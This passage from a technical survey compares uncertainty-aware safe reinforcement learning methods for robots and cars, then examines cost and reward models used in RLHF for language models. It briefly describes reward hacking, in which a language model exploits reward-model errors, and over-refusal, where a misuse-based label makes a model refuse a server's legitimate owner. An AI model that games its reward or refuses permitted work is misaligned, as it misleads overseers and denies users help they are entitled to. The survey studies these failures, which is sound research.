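Here $c_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions across models, and the designer chooses $\lambda$. The margin depends only on ignorance, because each $c_m$ already averages over the noise.

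The second rule limits the tail of the cost distribution, as UAICRL does with $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] \le d$. The tail reflects noise if the distribution comes from a single model, but the total risk from noise and ignorance if the distribution is averaged over all plausible models.

The third rule hands over to a known safe controller when ignorance passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{the learned controller's action} & \text{if } \sigma < \tau, \\ \text{the fallback controller's action} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

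The table applies all three to the delivery car's four models.

| State | Average | Average plus $2\sigma$ | Maximum | Average over worst quarter | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Underpass | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Bridge | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

A threshold on $\sigma$ alone would let the car drive over the crossing, where half of all passes are unsafe. The tail average does not distinguish the crossing from the underpass. Both versions of the first rule respond strongly to the single high prediction at the bridge, which barely raises mutual information.

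With a limit of 0.01, the plain average already rules out all three states. Pessimism changes the decision only where the average is below the limit. If nine models give a road a violation probability of 0.001 and a tenth gives 0.05, the average is 0.006 and the road passes. The average plus $2\sigma$ is 0.035 and the maximum is 0.05, so both versions of the first rule would reject the road.

### Raising the estimate where models disagree

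Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the first rule with a handover in an algorithm called SOOPER. A robot starts with a cautious controller, trained in a simulator or on old recordings, and learns a better one on the job. Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious controller from there on:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c_t + \lambda\,\sigma_t\big)\Big],$$

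where $\sigma_t$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the next state. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the limit, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise the cautious controller takes over.

Suppose the limit is 5 unsafe steps and the car has used 2. The model predicts 2 more, and the disagreement along the way adds up to 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$ the total is 4.8, so the car goes ahead, but with $\lambda = 2$ it is 5.6, so the car hands over to the cautious controller. The car can enter places the cautious controller would avoid, as long as that controller could still get it out within the limit.

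SOOPER also adds a multiple of $\sigma_t$ to the reward when it plans what to try next. It therefore penalizes ignorance when checking safety and rewards it when exploring, combining the opposite signs from the simulated control trials.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious controller is safe and that the ensemble's confidence ranges contain the true dynamics. It also requires a very large $\lambda$, proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a four-dimensional state and the remaining constants set to 1, ensemble disagreement one tenth the size of the noise adds about 30 to the cost of each step, although the largest possible real cost is 1. A robot that used this value would almost never leave the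 cautious controller. In an experiment where a cart swings up a pole, higher values of $\lambda$ kept the cost within the limit, while lower values earned more reward.

In simulation, the cautious controllers were trained under slightly wrong physics, and learning then continued under the right physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. It also remained safe when random disturbances of up to 0.25 changed the robot's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1.

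The hardware test of SOOPER used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder impacts counted for more. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the reward of its cautious controller and stayed within the limit throughout. This is the best evidence in this section that pessimism about ignorance works outside a simulator. The test doesn't show whether a penalty on total variance would have worked as well, because SOOPER was not compared with one.

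### Taking the worst of several predictions

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum instead. Their agents adapt to a new task by taking the history of recent attempts as input, without any change to their parameters. Several critics, networks that predict the total future cost of an action, are trained in advance. At each step the shield compares the highest of their predictions with the remaining budget $B$ and multiplies the action's weight by

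$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\ \max_m Q_m - B)\big).$$

If four critics predict costs of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.7 and the remaining budget is 2, their average of 1.75 is within the budget, but the maximum exceeds it by 1.7, so the action keeps only 18 percent of its weight. The shield makes such actions less likely but doesn't forbid them. Its strength depends on the unit of cost, since an excess of €1.70 becomes 170 if the designer measures cost in cents.

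The number of critics acts as an implicit $\lambda$. If their predictions are normally distributed, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. Adding critics therefore makes the agent more cautious, even if they disagree no more than before.

Kwon and colleagues compared the shield with SCARED, the unshielded method it builds on. On a task where the agent must find a goal in a dark room, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On a four-legged robot, the return rose by 31 percent and the cost fell by 74 percent. On two navigation tasks, the shielded agent's costs were higher at first but lower from the second or third episode. On Half-Cheetah, the cost fell by 81 percent, but the return also fell, by 39 percent. They attribute the shielded agent's caution on Half-Cheetah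 to errors in predicting the next state, which were largest on that robot.

Violations occurred mainly when the budget was close to zero, where even a small error in the critics exceeds it. This is a concern for a car with a limit of 0.01. The ablations vary the number of candidate actions and replace the soft weights with a hard filter, but they don't replace the maximum with the average. The gains are therefore stronger evidence for checking actions against a budget than for pessimism about ignorance.

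### Caution only where the critic is ignorant

Pessimism can also go too far. A conservative safety critic raises its cost estimates to avoid underestimating danger, but this can make the estimates so uniform that the policy can't tell which direction is safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, therefore concentrate the caution where the critic is ignorant. Their Uncertain Safety Critic needs no ensemble. It measures ignorance as

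$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the critic's weights, the $g_i$ are the gradients for a batch of recorded examples, and $\delta$ keeps the matrix invertible. Grünefeld and colleagues' cheaper measure treats all weights as equally uncertain. Here, a weight that the recorded examples already determine counts for less. The caution applied to an example is proportional to $\ln(1+u)$, and doubles if its predicted cost is above average.

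A second step, refinement, takes the examples with the highest $u$ and trains the critic towards costs interpolated from nearby examples it is more certain about. The table gives average reward, then average cost.

| Task (limit) | Conservative critic | Weighted by ignorance | Weighted, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.56, 1.06 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.44 | 8.84, 5.05 |
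| CarButton1 (5) | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.31, 6.37 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.49, 8.02 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −1.53, 3.91 | 0.55, 3.34 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 4.13, 2.71 | 6.64, 0.62 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The middle column shows the effect of weighting by ignorance most directly. Compared with the conservative critic, this variant never earned less reward, but it had higher costs on all four navigation tasks. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between episodes. The full method had the lowest cost of the three on five tasks but met the limit on only two. The main reported result, about 40 percent fewer violations, is relative to an agent with no safety constraint.

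On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's cost map with the true one. The error in the map's slopes was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic. This supports their explanation of why conservative critics give policies so little guidance.

Like UAICRL's generated trajectories, refinement relies on interpolation, which adds no information about the true cost. If the nearest familiar examples to the flooded underpass are dry underpasses, refinement will make the flooded one look safe. The loss function may also be a problem. If its signs are printed correctly, it raises the predicted cost of recorded actions relative to random alternatives, so untried actions get comparatively lower predicted costs.

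### Limiting the tail while seeking ignorance

ORAC, the algorithm that McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present, treats noise pessimistically and ignorance optimistically. Each critic predicts the quantiles of the future cost, and the policy must keep the CVaR under the limit. When the agent explores, ORAC replaces each quantile with

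$$\hat q_k = \bar q_k - \beta\,\sigma_k ,$$

where $\bar q_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that quantile across the critics. It also adds a similar bonus to the predicted reward. Unfamiliar actions therefore look cheaper and more rewarding than the average prediction suggests.

A limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst episodes, can reject a risky path that a limit on average cost would accept. In a small maze, for example, the short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 10 percent of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average, which is within the limit. Its average cost over the worst 5 percent of episodes is 20, so only the long path passes the CVaR limit.

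An agent without risk aversion always took the short path. WCSAC, an earlier algorithm with the same CVaR limit, learned the long path in 30 percent of ten training runs and often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and stopped exploring. ORAC learned the long path in 80 percent of runs. When a guard was present in 15 percent of episodes, WCSAC learned the long path in 60 percent of runs and ORAC in 100 percent.

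This comparison isolates one use of the split fairly well, since both algorithms have the same limit and the same number of critics. The results on larger tasks are less striking. In one task, a simulated robot had to press buttons among obstacles, with a limit of 10 on the average over the worst half of episodes. ORAC averaged 9.6 and WCSAC 11.9, for almost the same reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes, both exceeded it, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. In a simulated building with random power cuts, both met the limit and ORAC earned about 8 percent more reward.

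McCarthy and colleagues also varied the number of cost critics on the button task. The table gives the average cost over the worst half or quarter of episodes, again with a limit of 10.

| Critics | Worst half, WCSAC | Worst half, ORAC | Worst quarter, WCSAC | Worst quarter, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
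| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

The results show no consistent trend with ensemble size. A larger ensemble should estimate ignorance better, because two critics should understate the variance of their predictions by about half. But most of these figures come from four training runs, and differences between runs were large enough to hide such an effect.

ORAC is designed to produce a policy that is safe after training, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training. Optimism about unfamiliar costs is acceptable in a simulator, but on a public road it could lead a car to drive into a flooded underpass.

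### One limit on noise and ignorance together

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, add the two variances and limit the sum. Their robot uses a control barrier function, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The robot may approach the edge only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. If $b$ is the margin by which an action satisfies this condition, the controller requires

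$$\mathbb{E}[b] - k_p\sqrt{N + I}\ \ge\ \zeta ,$$

where $N$ is the noise variance, $I$ is the ignorance variance, and $\zeta$ is a small reserve. The factor $k_p$ comes from the bell curve and depends on the required probability $p$ of satisfying the condition. It is 1.28 for $p = 0.9$ and 0 for $p = 0.5$.

The ignorance term is the variance across an anchored ensemble, whose networks each stay close to their own random starting weights. The noise term comes from another network trained to predict the ensemble's squared errors. Ataei and Dhiman tested the two terms on a simple curve. On familiar inputs, the calibration error was 0.49 for the ensemble alone, 0.07 for a single network with a learned error estimate, and 0.07 for the combination. On unfamiliar inputs, it was 0.20 for the ensemble, 0.24 for the single network, and 0.08 for the combination.

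They then had a simulated wheeled robot circle a couch without touching it or the walls, while learning its own dynamics. The table gives the percentage of steps that failed, counting only steps where a barrier condition was active.

| Uncertainty used | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance only | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Noise only | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
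| Both | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The rate was 24.2 percent with no allowance for uncertainty. Allowing for both noise and ignorance was safest at three settings, and allowing for ignorance alone was safest at the other two, so adding the noise term made little difference.

In the first column, $p = 0.5$ and the factor $k_p$ is zero, so the formula does not depend on uncertainty. The two versions with an ensemble still failed far less often than the one without, probably because an average of several networks predicts the motion better than a single network does. Some of the apparent benefit of measuring ignorance may therefore come from better predictions.

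When uncertainty is very high, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. The controller then retrains on the same data and, if there is still no such action, scales the uncertainty down until one passes. The safety margin is therefore weakest where uncertainty is highest, which is a good reason to have a fallback controller.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, give noise and ignorance separate thresholds. Their simulated car approaches intersections where it can't see all the traffic. Each network $k$ in an ensemble predicts the quantiles $Z_{k,q}$ of the future reward, and the car follows the learned policy only if

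$$\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,q}]\big) < \sigma_a^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_q[Z_{k,q}]\big) < \sigma_e^2 .$$

The first variance measures noise and the second measures ignorance. If either is too high, a predefined backup policy takes over. Every network also includes a random part that stays fixed during training, so that the networks' predictions still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

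Hoel and colleagues report that the noise estimate lets the car trade speed against risk, and that the ignorance estimate identifies situations the car wasn't trained on. Both estimates lead to the same handover, but only the ignorance estimate is a reason to collect more training data.

These two variances don't always add up to the total. In the €5 manoeuvre, one model predicts exactly €5 and the other predicts either nothing or €10. Averaging their quantiles gives €2.50 and €7.50, with a variance of 6.25. Both models have a mean of €5, so the ignorance variance is zero, but the total variance is 12.5. Half of the total variance is therefore not checked against either threshold.

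The designer also has to choose the thresholds. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* sets the ignorance threshold by conformal prediction, which calibrates it on held-out data. In the basic form of this method, an engineer might take 999 ignorance scores from normal operation and use the 950th smallest as the threshold. A new score from normal operation then exceeds it at most 5 percent of the time. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many real hazards go undetected.

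The filter treats predictions above the threshold as failures, like known hazards, and looks ahead for actions that keep the robot away from both. It looks ahead because a handover at the edge of the underpass may come too late. In simulation and on a real robot arm controlled from camera images, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed safe, familiar actions.

Every handover depends on a fallback that is safe in the state where it takes over. Braking is a common choice, but it doesn't help the agent learn its task. Wendl and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot after halving the radius of its goal area. A fallback that only braked kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER's cautious controller, which had learned to reach the original, larger goal.

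### Whether a safety limit needs the split

RAZER's safety constraint limits total risk, without separating noise from ignorance, because a collision does the same damage whatever its cause. A total is also less sensitive to errors in how risk is split between the two. On the cobbled street, the ensemble counted a shared error of €3 as noise. A limit on ignorance would miss that error completely, while a limit on the total, such as DADEE's, would include it.

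This argument is convincing for a single trip but not for a limit on many trips. The busy road and the new road both have an expected damage of €10 and a total variance of 25. On either road, one trip has a 21 percent chance of costing more than €14. Now suppose the car takes the same road 100 times without revising its model. Noise partly averages out over the trips, but ignorance doesn't, so the variance of the total is

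$$100\,N + 100^2\,I .$$

The standard deviation of the total is €303 on the busy road and €401 on the new one. The chance that the total exceeds €1,400 is about 9 percent on the busy road and 16 percent on the new one. A company that limits the yearly damage of a whole fleet therefore needs to separate noise from ignorance, even if the rule for a single trip doesn't require it. The abstention theorem described earlier shows that the same is true of a car that can ask for help under separate limits on loss and regret.

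The split also matters when the two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. The clearest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' robot arm, where both controllers used the same two signals and the same thresholds. The merged score did worse than no score for all four changes in weight or friction that they tried, including the heavier cube, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. With the heavier cube, it triggered the unneeded sensor correction on 17 percent of steps. Reducing every movement without measuring uncertainty succeeded in 78.3 percent of attempts, better than the merged score but worse than separate remedies.

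Kumar and colleagues then varied how strongly the controller reduced movements. With the heavier cube, stronger reductions lowered the merged controller's success rate from 71.8 to 68.2 percent, while the rate with separate remedies stayed between 82.8 and 84.2 percent. These trials isolate the value of separate remedies but not that of the entropy or variance split itself. They measured successful lifts rather than safety violations.

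A direct test of the dispute would keep the models fixed and compare a limit on total variance with one that weights noise and ignorance separately. DADEE's comparison comes closest, but its noise-only version also replaced the ensemble with a single network. The test would also have to add up costs over many trips with the same model, because a limit on single trips would hide the main advantage of separating noise from ignorance.

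## Experiments with cost and reward models for language models

In the terms used so far, a language model is a controller that receives a prompt as its state and produces a whole answer as its action. A sensor such as a collision switch can't measure the harm in an answer, so a cost model has to learn it from people's judgements. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model keeps the trained model from changing too much.

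### A cost model for harmful answers

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) trains a cost model for harmfulness alongside a reward model for helpfulness. Annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then compare two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the more harmless one. With a single overall preference, each annotator would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

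For a pair in which answer $y_1$ is the more harmful, the cost model $C$ minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) \;-\; \ln\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) \;-\; \ln\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 5 to both would not change it. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. We can therefore read $\sigma(C)$ roughly as the probability of an "unsafe" label, which is 0.88 for a cost of 2.

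Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost to at most $-d$ instead, using the adjustable weight $\lambda$ from constrained reinforcement learning. Harmless answers can then compensate for harmful ones. For example, nineteen answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.45.

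Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. Its answers changed so much that the share of labelled pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the third. A cost model fitted only to the first round would have had to score answers increasingly unlike its training data, and a single cost model gives no estimate of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data.

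### Split annotators and unfamiliar prompts

Uncertainty about harm has two main sources here. Annotators may disagree about a familiar kind of answer, or the prompt may be unlike anything they have labelled. Suppose four cost models compare two pairs of answers. The first pair is about the dose of a common medicine, and annotators are evenly split on it. The second pair responds to a request in a dialect missing from the training data.

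| Pair | Cost differences | Probability that the first is more harmful | Average | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Dialect | −3, −2, 2, 3 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.415 |

The average is 0.5 in both cases, as it was at the crossing and the underpass, but only the second prediction would probably change much with more labels.

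A predicted preference of 0.5 also doesn't show how harmful the two answers are. Two working recipes for a poison might both have a cost of 5, and two polite refusals a cost of −5. The predicted preference is 0.5 within each pair, with 0.693 nats of noise, although the models are almost certain which pair is harmful. The safe/unsafe label of each answer has only 0.04 nats of noise. A designer who wants to know how uncertain a harm score is should therefore split the entropy of that label into noise and ignorance, as well as that of the comparison.

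Disagreement between annotators limits how much a model can learn from a comparison. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent. If every annotator picks the majority's answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability is between 0.72 and 0.85, and the noise is between 0.59 and 0.42 nats. One comparison can then provide at most 0.10 to 0.28 nats of information. These agreement rates are for preferences in general and may differ for harm.

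Clearer labelling instructions can remove some of the noise. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) labels an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, regardless of the user's apparent intention. Annotators therefore don't have to guess whether a question about hacking a server comes from an attacker or from the server's owner. But the label now measures potential for misuse, so a language model trained on it will refuse the owner too.

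### Choosing which answers to compare

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made the first attempt to choose comparisons by disagreement. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models, each with 417 million parameters, on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and resampled dataset. The algorithm could request 4,096 labels, each time picking the most promising of 16 random pairs. Neither choosing pairs by total uncertainty nor choosing them by the variance of the members' predicted preferences, which measures ignorance, gave significantly better results than random selection over five seeds.

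To find out why, they replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on all the data, so they knew the true probability of every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and the regret was only 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement thus identified the errors poorly, even in a test that could not reveal errors the ensemble shared with the model that supplied the labels.

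Melo and colleagues returned to the same data with a larger language model of 7 billion parameters. They froze it, used its internal features as inputs, and trained an ensemble of small networks on top. Their first result agreed with the earlier one: plain BALD, which uses the full entropy split, was no better than random selection on the Reddit summaries. The method filled its batches of 320 with near-repeats, and only about 70 percent of the prompts in a batch were distinct. BatchBALD corrects for such overlap, but Melo and colleagues considered it too slow at this scale. They instead chose the pair with the highest value of

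$$\text{mutual information} + \beta \times \text{entropy of the selected prompts},$$

where the second term is higher when a new prompt lies far from those already selected. This needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood. On news articles, a different kind of text from the training data, it needed 68 percent fewer. The saving on Reddit was almost the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

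One of their ablations is this section's most direct test of the split between noise and ignorance. They replaced mutual information with predictive entropy and kept the diversity term, and the results were much worse, as we would expect with annotators who disagree so often. Part of the gap may be due to scale, because predictive entropy is larger than mutual information, so diversity had less influence on the choice if $\beta$ stayed the same. Removing the uncertainty term also made the results worse, so diversity alone does not explain the savings. However, the labels were about the quality of summaries, and these trials did not use the resulting model to limit harm.

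Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, avoid an ensemble by applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer of one reward model, which has about 512 parameters. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picks two to compare. It picks the first by Thompson sampling from the approximate posterior. It picks the second using two criteria, blended by a weight $\alpha$, that favor a strong rival and a high variance of the predicted preference. That variance is the ignorance part of the variance split, and the method does not use the noise part.

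The experiments use a model with only 70 million parameters and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new pairs. The baseline compares two randomly chosen answers.

| Choice of second answer | 1,400 comparisons (three runs) | 3,500 comparisons (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance only ($\alpha=0$) | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| Equal blend ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.597 | 0.616 |
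| Strong rival only ($\alpha=1$) | 0.593 | 0.635 |
| Baseline | 0.561 | 0.549 |

Every version beat the baseline, but the variance criterion added almost nothing with 1,400 comparisons, and the best version with 3,500 did not use it. Most of the gain must come from comparing strong answers, although the posterior still influences the choice of the first one. The baseline was less accurate with more data, which shows how little one can conclude from a single run. Another reward model replaced the annotators, so the trial did not test how the method handles disagreement between people.

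### Reward models that predict a distribution

The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two kinds of reward model that report uncertainty. One kind predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, and the variance of that distribution reflects ambiguity in the human data. The other kind keeps a posterior over the model's weights, which reflects ignorance. The model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) is of the first kind and deals only with noise.

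Noise in the reward is hard to predict from preference labels, because the labels are random even when the rewards are fixed. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the two assumptions in use. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each answer has one fixed reward and only the choice between answers is random. The alternative treats the rewards as random too, which pulls the predicted preference towards 0.5. A reward difference of 2 with a noise variance of 8 gives a preference of about 0.73, and so does a difference of 1 with no reward noise, so a single comparison cannot show which is right. A model can separate the two only through patterns across many pairs, and those depend on its assumptions about how rewards vary.

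Some methods use an ensemble of models that each predict a variance, so they can estimate both parts of the variance split. *RewardUQ* lists the reward models of Lou and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues in both categories. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead computes one uncertainty score for an answer from the overlap between predicted reward distributions. The paper reports that this score captures both noise and ignorance better than earlier reward models do, and that penalizing the reward by it reduces reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model. But a designer cannot tell from a single score whether the uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance, and therefore whether to request more labels.

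The experiments in *RewardUQ* compare four ways of estimating ignorance: small ensembles on frozen features, ensembles that adapt every layer, dropout, and a Laplace approximation for a linear last layer. The base models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets from 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The researchers scored each method by how often it was confidently right or confidently wrong on held-out comparisons. No method was best in every setting. The choice of starting model had more effect than the choice of method, and the two methods with frozen features did much better when the starting model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test the estimates in active learning or reinforcement learning.

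The comparison also showed that ensemble members can assign different rewards while predicting the same preferences. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict a 0.73 probability that the first answer is preferred, but their rewards for each answer differ by 5. This difference doesn't measure ignorance, because preference comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the ensembles' training loss that centres the rewards near zero. Safe RLHF's cost model needs such a term less because its safe/unsafe labels fix the zero point.

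### Pessimism about rewards and costs

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, use disagreement to make training more cautious. They attached ten linear output layers ("heads") to one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and trained them on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens (short pieces of text). The adjusted reward is

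$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the heads. The new model can therefore move away from the original freely where the heads agree, but only a little where they disagree. The method uses a single variance, which reflects ignorance and the randomness of training, and has no separate term for annotators' noise.

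They trained 40 models this way and compared them with ordinarily trained models, using a larger reward model as the judge. The original GPT-2 averaged 0.19, the cautious models 0.22 and the ordinary ones 0.34. The variance across training runs was 0.012 for the cautious models and 0.06 for the ordinary ones.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, under their assumptions, the cautious method is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a model worse than the original. In their experiments, however, it seems more likely to do so. If scores are normally distributed, about 39 percent of cautious models would fall below the original model's 0.19, compared with 27 percent of ordinary ones, because the cautious average is barely above 0.19. The cautious method does better in the worst cases, where the lowest 5 percent of scores would lie below 0.04, compared with −0.06 for ordinary training.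 Whether this justifies giving up most of the improvement depends on how much harm a very poor answer does, and for film reviews it does little.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply pessimism to the cost instead. Their method trains a language model under the limit

$$\bar C + K\,S \le \tau ,$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs of sampled answers, and $K$ depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. The model must then pass a statistical test on prompts held back from training. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model at all. In trials with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Chittepu and colleagues report that the method produced safe models with high probability and improved both harmlessness and helpfulness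 over earlier methods.

The confidence bound accounts for error from sampling prompts and answers, but not for error in the cost model. Suppose 1,000 sampled answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. The 95 percent upper bound on the average is −0.29, so the language model passes a limit of zero. With 100,000 answers, the bound tightens to −0.48. If the cost model's scores are too low by 1 on average, the true average is 0.5, yet the language model passes both tests. $S$ measures how much predicted harm varies between answers, which is neither annotators' noise nor the cost model's ignorance. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's two label terms. Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so a designer needs other evidence to give the limit $\tau$ a meaning.

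More recent theory relates the various rules for pessimism to one another. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the worst predictions but pays for each shift. With the signs reversed, their formula turns the predictions of $M$ cost models into

$$\tilde c = \beta \ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m} e^{c_m/\beta}\Big) .$$

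The formula gives the average of the models' costs when $\beta$ is very large and the maximum when it is very small. If eight of ten models give an answer a cost of −2 and two give it 3, the average is −1 and the answer looks safe. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 1.42, so the two high costs are enough to make the answer count as unsafe.

A common shortcut adds a multiple of the variance to the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact for normal distributions if the multiple is $1/(2\beta)$. In the example, the shortcut gives 1 for $\beta = 1$ but 7 for $\beta = 0.25$, although no model predicted more than 3. They still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few models are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape well beyond its average and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five models.

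Like a limit on the tail, the formula penalizes ignorance if the distribution is a posterior over the last layer, and noise if it comes from a quantile model. With a quantile model, an answer on which annotators are split is penalized permanently. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance should track epistemic uncertainty, but they offer no experiments, and their formula does not separate epistemic uncertainty from noise.

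### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Almost all of these ensembles start from a single pretrained language model, because training several is very expensive. Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why the members of their ensemble were too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels only because it keeps each member close to the pretrained model, which also limits how much the members disagree.

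Suppose the pretrained model is frozen and each linear head computes a cost $\theta^\top z$ from the model's features $z$ of an answer. If a harmful answer written in an unusual code has nearly the same features as a harmless one, every head gives the two nearly the same cost. Disagreement between heads therefore reflects ignorance about how to use the features, but not about whether the features are adequate.

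A possible example is the tendency of Safe RLHF's cost model to react to keywords. Pandit and colleagues give two safe answers that it scored as unsafe. One said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without tools and advised calling a locksmith, and the other refused to help with social engineering because it was "dangerous and unethical". They chose these cases to promote their own cost model, and an ensemble might not repeat a single model's errors. But heads that share features and labels could easily learn the same shortcut. The reverse error, a low cost for harmful advice that avoids the usual words, would be more dangerous.

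Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 2 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The disagreement between the models reflects only the individual part. A designer who raises the average predicted cost by two standard deviations of that disagreement adds 1, and would expect the true cost to exceed the result about 2 percent of the time. With ten models, the true cost exceeds it 31 percent of the time. More models would not help, because averaging removes only the individual errors. Taking the highest prediction is no safeguard either. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the most pessimistic member's score can work worse than the average when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

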